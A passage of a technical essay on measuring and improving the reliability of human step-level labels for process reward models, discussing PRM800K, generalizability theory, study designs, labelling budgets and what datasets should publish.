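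The usual Dawid–Skene algorithm also fails when each item has only one label, because it rates every worker as perfect, as Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) note in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*. They instead train a model on the raw labels and estimate each worker's accuracy by comparing the worker's labels with the model's predictions. Workers who guess will disagree with the model more often than careful ones. They then weight the labels by these estimates and train again. A developer could try this on any step-label dataset that identifies its labellers. However, a PRM may learn the mistakes that most labellers share, which would make a labeller who catches those mistakes look unreliable.

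If a study holds a source of noise constant, its effect on particular steps is counted in the step component, which makes the labels look more reliable than they are. Suppose all the labellers in the example used the same instructions, and 0.03 of the 0.12 for steps is really an effect of the wording on particular steps. Only the remaining 0.09 counts as signal, because the labels should hold under a different but equally sensible wording. Reliability with three labellers is then 0.61, not 0.82, because all three share the same wording. If each used a different version, it would be 0.71.

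Brennan's 2003 paper gives a real example of the same effect, from a California programme in which students did science tasks and several raters scored each one. Five tasks with three raters gave an index of 0.70, while ten tasks with one rater gave 0.80 with only ten scores per student instead of 15. Extra raters barely improved reliability because raters hardly differed, while students' results varied a lot from task to task. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) similarly found that a single human rater needed at least four essay prompts of each type to reach the target reliability.

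### Five designs

The most informative design is a fully crossed core set, in which every labeller judges every step. Twelve labellers could judge 60 solutions of ten steps each, including the steps after the first error. This would require 7,200 labels, less than 1% of the number in PRM800K. The design separates the variation in labels due to steps, solutions and labellers, and shows whether labellers' errors cluster within solutions.

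Its weakness is the small number of labellers. The standard error of the labeller component is roughly 43% of its value with 12 labellers and 32% with 20, and labelling more steps hardly reduces it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests that compare AI systems. Once the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

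Linked batches, in which labellers share some of their solutions, are a cheaper way to measure noise across a whole workforce. Suppose 40 labellers each read ten anchor solutions, which everyone labels, and 40 other solutions, each of which goes to two people. At about ten steps per solution, the project gets about 20,000 step labels on 810 solutions. Partners should rotate, because if Ann always shares her solutions with Ben, the pair can be compared with everyone else only on the anchors.

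Ten anchors are enough for a rough estimate of severity. If the remainder is 0.07 and errors within a solution have a correlation of 0.2, each labeller's flag rate has a margin of error of about 9 points with ten anchors and 6 with 20. Sunkavalli found that regrading 20 essays could detect four of five changes in severity between versions of a language model, while detecting the smallest change took about 100. The hate speech scale that Sachdeva and Boudol used had 70 anchor comments, each with more than 200 annotations.

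Labellers may start to recognise the anchors and take more care over them, so the project should replace some in each round. With linked batches, most combinations of labeller and solution have no labels, so the simple formulas above don't apply. *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses* (Smith and Kline, 2025) gives a tutorial on methods for such data.

Having the same people relabel solutions without seeing their first labels splits the remaining variance into inconsistency and lasting differences of opinion. Twenty labellers could each relabel 30 solutions they had already labelled a month earlier, producing 6,000 labels in total. If they changed 6% of their labels, half of that, 0.03, would be the variance due to inconsistency, leaving 0.04 of the 0.07 for lasting differences.

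This split shows how much a project gains by asking the same person again. Three labels from one person would have a reliability of 0.67, compared with 0.82 for labels from three people. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) treats repeated queries to one expert as equivalent to a pool of annotators. That holds only if the expert's mistakes are independent each time, which this design would test. The design's main weakness is that people who remember their earlier label will look more consistent than they are.

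Randomly assigning labellers to instruction versions would provide the controlled comparison that Yasunaga and colleagues' pilots lacked. Half of 40 labellers could use OpenAI's Great, Okay and Bad, and the other half could answer two questions, whether the step is true and whether it helps. If everyone labels the same 50 solutions, the project collects about 20,000 step judgments. Because some labellers are stricter than others, the difference in flag rates between the two groups of 20 would still have a margin of error of 6 percentage points, however many solutions they label. Having each person use both versions would remove that noise, but habits from the first version would probably carry over to the second.

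Measuring accuracy, which none of these four designs does, requires steps already known to be right or wrong, from planted errors or a proof checker. Estimating a miss rate near 40% to within 5 points takes about 370 judgements of wrong steps, and estimating a false alarm rate near 3% to within 1 point takes about 1,100 judgements of correct steps. Each flawed solution should contain only one error, so that the judgements are nearly independent. Many solutions should contain no errors, because labellers who expect an error will look for one.

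The main difficulty is that labelers miss some kinds of error more often than others. A project would therefore need about 370 judgements each for arithmetic slips, gaps in reasoning and persuasive false claims. Planted errors also may not resemble the ones solvers make themselves. Errors that a proof checker finds in real solutions are more realistic, but this method covers only steps that someone can translate faithfully into the checker's formal language.

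### The shared solutions in PRM800K

PRM800K already contains a partly crossed set, in which many people labelled the same solutions. Each record gives the labeller's code, the time of submission and the time spent, and marks screening questions and control problems. The 30 screening questions and the 10 to 20 control problems in each of ten rounds should provide 130 to 230 of these shared solutions. No published analysis of their labels appears to exist.

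The 30 screening questions could show how much labellers differ in severity and how often two of them choose the same first error. The control problems could show whether those differences shrank as OpenAI trained its labellers and removed the weaker ones. Lightman and colleagues used the results to prepare teaching material on common mistakes, so some change seems likely. Because the labeller codes link these results to the rest of the dataset, an analyst could also check whether labellers who were strict on the shared solutions flagged earlier steps elsewhere.

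However, screening distorts the estimates. OpenAI admitted people because they did well on these questions, so some of their success was luck. Suppose candidates' long-run match rates average 75%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. On a 30-question test, chance alone would also produce a standard deviation of about 8 points. Those who pass would average about 84% on the test but only about 80% on later problems. The control problems avoid this bias only until OpenAI began using them to decide whom to remove. If the files leave out candidates who failed, the labels will also understate how much an unscreened workforce would disagree.

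The shared solutions may not be typical either. In each one, researchers marked the steps that it would be "reasonable to label as incorrect". This wording allows more than one acceptable answer. That is sensible for a test of labellers, but it makes a match easier. Researchers probably also avoided solutions they could not agree on, which are the ones labellers would disagree on most.

Labellers stopped at their first negative label, so an analyst should compare first-error positions and treat each solution as one item. This leaves only 130 to 230 items. If the control problems were new in each round, no labeller judged the same problem twice, so the remaining noise cannot be split further.

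The released records lack gold labels, but experts could make new ones. The labeller in OpenAI's sample record spent 4.6 minutes on one solution, and at that pace one expert would need about 18 hours for 230 solutions. Three experts could label the solutions independently, discuss the disputed cases, and produce the first real estimate of PRM800K's false alarm and miss rates in a couple of weeks.

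### More solutions or more labels

A project with a fixed budget must choose between labelling more solutions and labelling the same ones again. Suppose labellers judge 80% of steps correctly, with the same accuracy on correct and incorrect steps, and their errors are independent. A budget for 30,000 labels could pay for one label for each of 30,000 steps or three for each of 10,000, in which case a majority vote would be right 90% of the time.

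For steps that the PRM gives about a 50% chance of being correct, the information in $n$ labels of accuracy $p$ is proportional to $n(2p-1)^2$. This gives 10,800 for single labels and about 6,300 for majority votes, so single labels are much better. For steps whose correctness is obvious from the text, the two options are about equal.

Preparing an item can cost considerably more than labelling it (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010, *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*). In this example, voting becomes the better choice once preparing an item costs more than 1.7 times as much as a label. That is unlikely for step labels, because a model writes solutions for almost nothing while a person may need minutes to check one.

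Khetan and colleagues derive that, for their own algorithm, one label per item is best if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. The result assumes two equally common classes and workers who are all equally accurate. In their experiments, one label per item was best even when workers were much less accurate than that. In one simulation with ten classes of images, only a fifth of the workers knew the answers and the rest guessed, yet one label per image gave the most accurate model. With a standard algorithm, which cannot identify the guessers from single labels, the model's accuracy improved as the number of labels per image rose to five.

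Other experiments also mostly suggest that repeated labelling matters only when labels are poor. *ActiveLab* (2023) simulated annotators on a robot navigation dataset and found relabelling vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, in human evaluations that rank systems, rating each of $n$ documents once gave more stable results than rating each of $n/2$ documents twice. But in *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), models that locate objects in images lost little accuracy when part of the budget went on repeated labels, which also allowed training methods that need several annotators.

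Step labels can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on which steps are counted. With a false alarm rate of 3%, a miss rate of 40% and 27% of steps wrong, labellers are right on 87% of steps, which favours single labels. On subtle errors alone, they are right only 60% of the time. Labelling more solutions also speeds up learning, but the PRM still ends up learning the labellers' acceptance rate. Majority votes change that rate, and in the earlier example they were enough to rank a sound 35-step solution above a flawed five-step one. Repeated labelling therefore becomes more attractive as the dataset grows and the PRM learns less from each additional solution.

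Paying for better labellers is another option. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at $1 with weak ones at $0.10, averaged over five simple classification tasks. With up to $64 to spend, weak labels alone were best. Between $256 and $1,024 a mixture was best, and above that only good labels were worth buying. The dollar amounts won't apply to mathematics, but the order probably will, since a small project needs more examples and a large one has the money to improve their quality.

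Projects can relabel only some of their data. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) concluded in *Get Another Label?* that choosing which items to relabel can bring substantial benefits, depending on label quality and cost. For step labels, good candidates are the steps where a trained PRM strongly disagrees with the label. Someone who sees neither the label nor the PRM's judgement should relabel these steps. This would catch many slips, but few of the errors that the PRM has learned from the labellers.

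Relabelled steps chosen in this way also can't be used to measure reliability, because they are the most doubtful ones. A random sample would work and cost little. If two people label each of 1,000 ten-step solutions and disagree on 16% of steps, the margin of error on that rate is about 1.2 points, allowing for correlated errors within solutions. In a dataset of 75,000 solutions, the second set of labels adds 1.3% to the labelling cost. Uesato and colleagues labelled 20% of their solutions twice, but they had fewer than 2,000.

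Once a step has several labels, the project should keep all of them. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) shows in a simplified setting that separate labels make it easier to train a model with accurate probabilities. Methods that use all the labels and describe the labelling process correctly also learn faster than methods that combine the labels into one. If that description is wrong, combining the labels is safer. Users who multiply a PRM's scores are treating them as probabilities, so more accurate probabilities are a good reason to try separate labels first.

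### Training on labels of known reliability

None of these studies would show how much labelling errors harm a PRM. To measure that, researchers would need to train several PRMs on the same solutions, using labels of a different, known quality for each.

Suppose five people from a pool of 40 independently judge every step of 5,000 solutions, and experts settle a gold label for each step with help from a proof checker. The 25,000 readings are a third of the number in PRM800K's training set. The researchers could then train PRMs from one base model on these sets of labels:

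| Training labels | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| One labeller per solution, chosen at random | The usual practice |
| Majority of three, and of five | The benefit of voting |
| Share of the five who accept the step | The benefit of keeping disagreement |
| Gold labels | The total harm from labelling errors |
| Gold labels with random flips, at the labellers' own error rates | The harm from random errors alone |

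The last row matters most. Its labels have the same false alarm and miss rates as a single labeller's, but their errors follow no pattern in the text. If the PRM trained on them does nearly as well as the one trained on gold labels, and much better than the one trained on a single labeller's labels, the harm comes from patterned errors, and better instructions would help more than extra votes. If the PRMs trained on the last row's labels and on a single labeller's labels do equally badly, the errors behave like random noise, and voting or a larger dataset should help.

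With the same labels, researchers can also test whether a fixed budget is better spent on more solutions or on more labels per solution, by comparing one label on each of the 5,000 solutions with five labels on each of 1,000. Every comparison needs several training runs, because Li and colleagues' results varied by at least half a point by chance.

The test labels must come from a source other than the 40 labellers. Resnick and colleagues warn against assuming that a classifier's errors are unrelated to errors in the labels used to score it. Here they are certainly related, because the PRMs learn from the labellers' mistakes and would get credit for repeating them. About 1,000 new solutions with gold labels would avoid this. The researchers should report false alarms and misses for each type of error. They should then use each PRM for best-of-N selection and as a reward in reinforcement learning,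 and check the trained solvers' reasoning as well as their answers.

Gold labels make less sense if labellers also rate usefulness, because reasonable people can differ about it. For such ratings, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a model against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. They also propose rater equivalence, the size of the smallest panel of people whose combined judgement scores better than the model. This is easier to interpret than an F1 score, since a PRM with a rater equivalence of three would be a better judge of steps than two people together.

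### What a dataset should publish

Much of this needs no new labelling if projects release what they already have.

| Item to publish | What others could do with it |
|---|---|
| Every label, with a code for the labeller, the time and the instruction version | Estimate severity, drift and the effect of wording |
| The labels from before any vote or discussion | Measure agreement independently of how the project settled disputes |
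| Discarded solutions and removed labellers' work, with reasons | Recalculate agreement without the filtering |
| A list of shared solutions and how the project chose them | Judge whether they are typical |
| Gold labels, all acceptable alternatives and who set them | Estimate false alarm and miss rates |
| The text, step divisions and extra material that labellers saw | Repeat the labelling under the same conditions |

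Papers should also publish the full table of label counts for each pair of labellers, with confidence intervals calculated by resampling whole solutions. They should report agreement separately for each type of step. In *PRO-Step*, for instance, two language models had a kappa of 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps.

A standard format would help because readers often can't tell what a project did. For *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021), a team of labellers recorded how machine-learning papers described their human-labelled data. The labellers all agreed on whether a paper reported the reliability of its labels in only 55.5% of cases, and alpha was 0.12. Alpha was low partly because one answer was much more common than the others, but a plain statement in each paper would have left little to disagree about.

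The most useful addition to PRM800K would be the gold labels for the screening and control problems. OpenAI has already made these labels, and anyone could use them to estimate how often its labellers were right on those problems.
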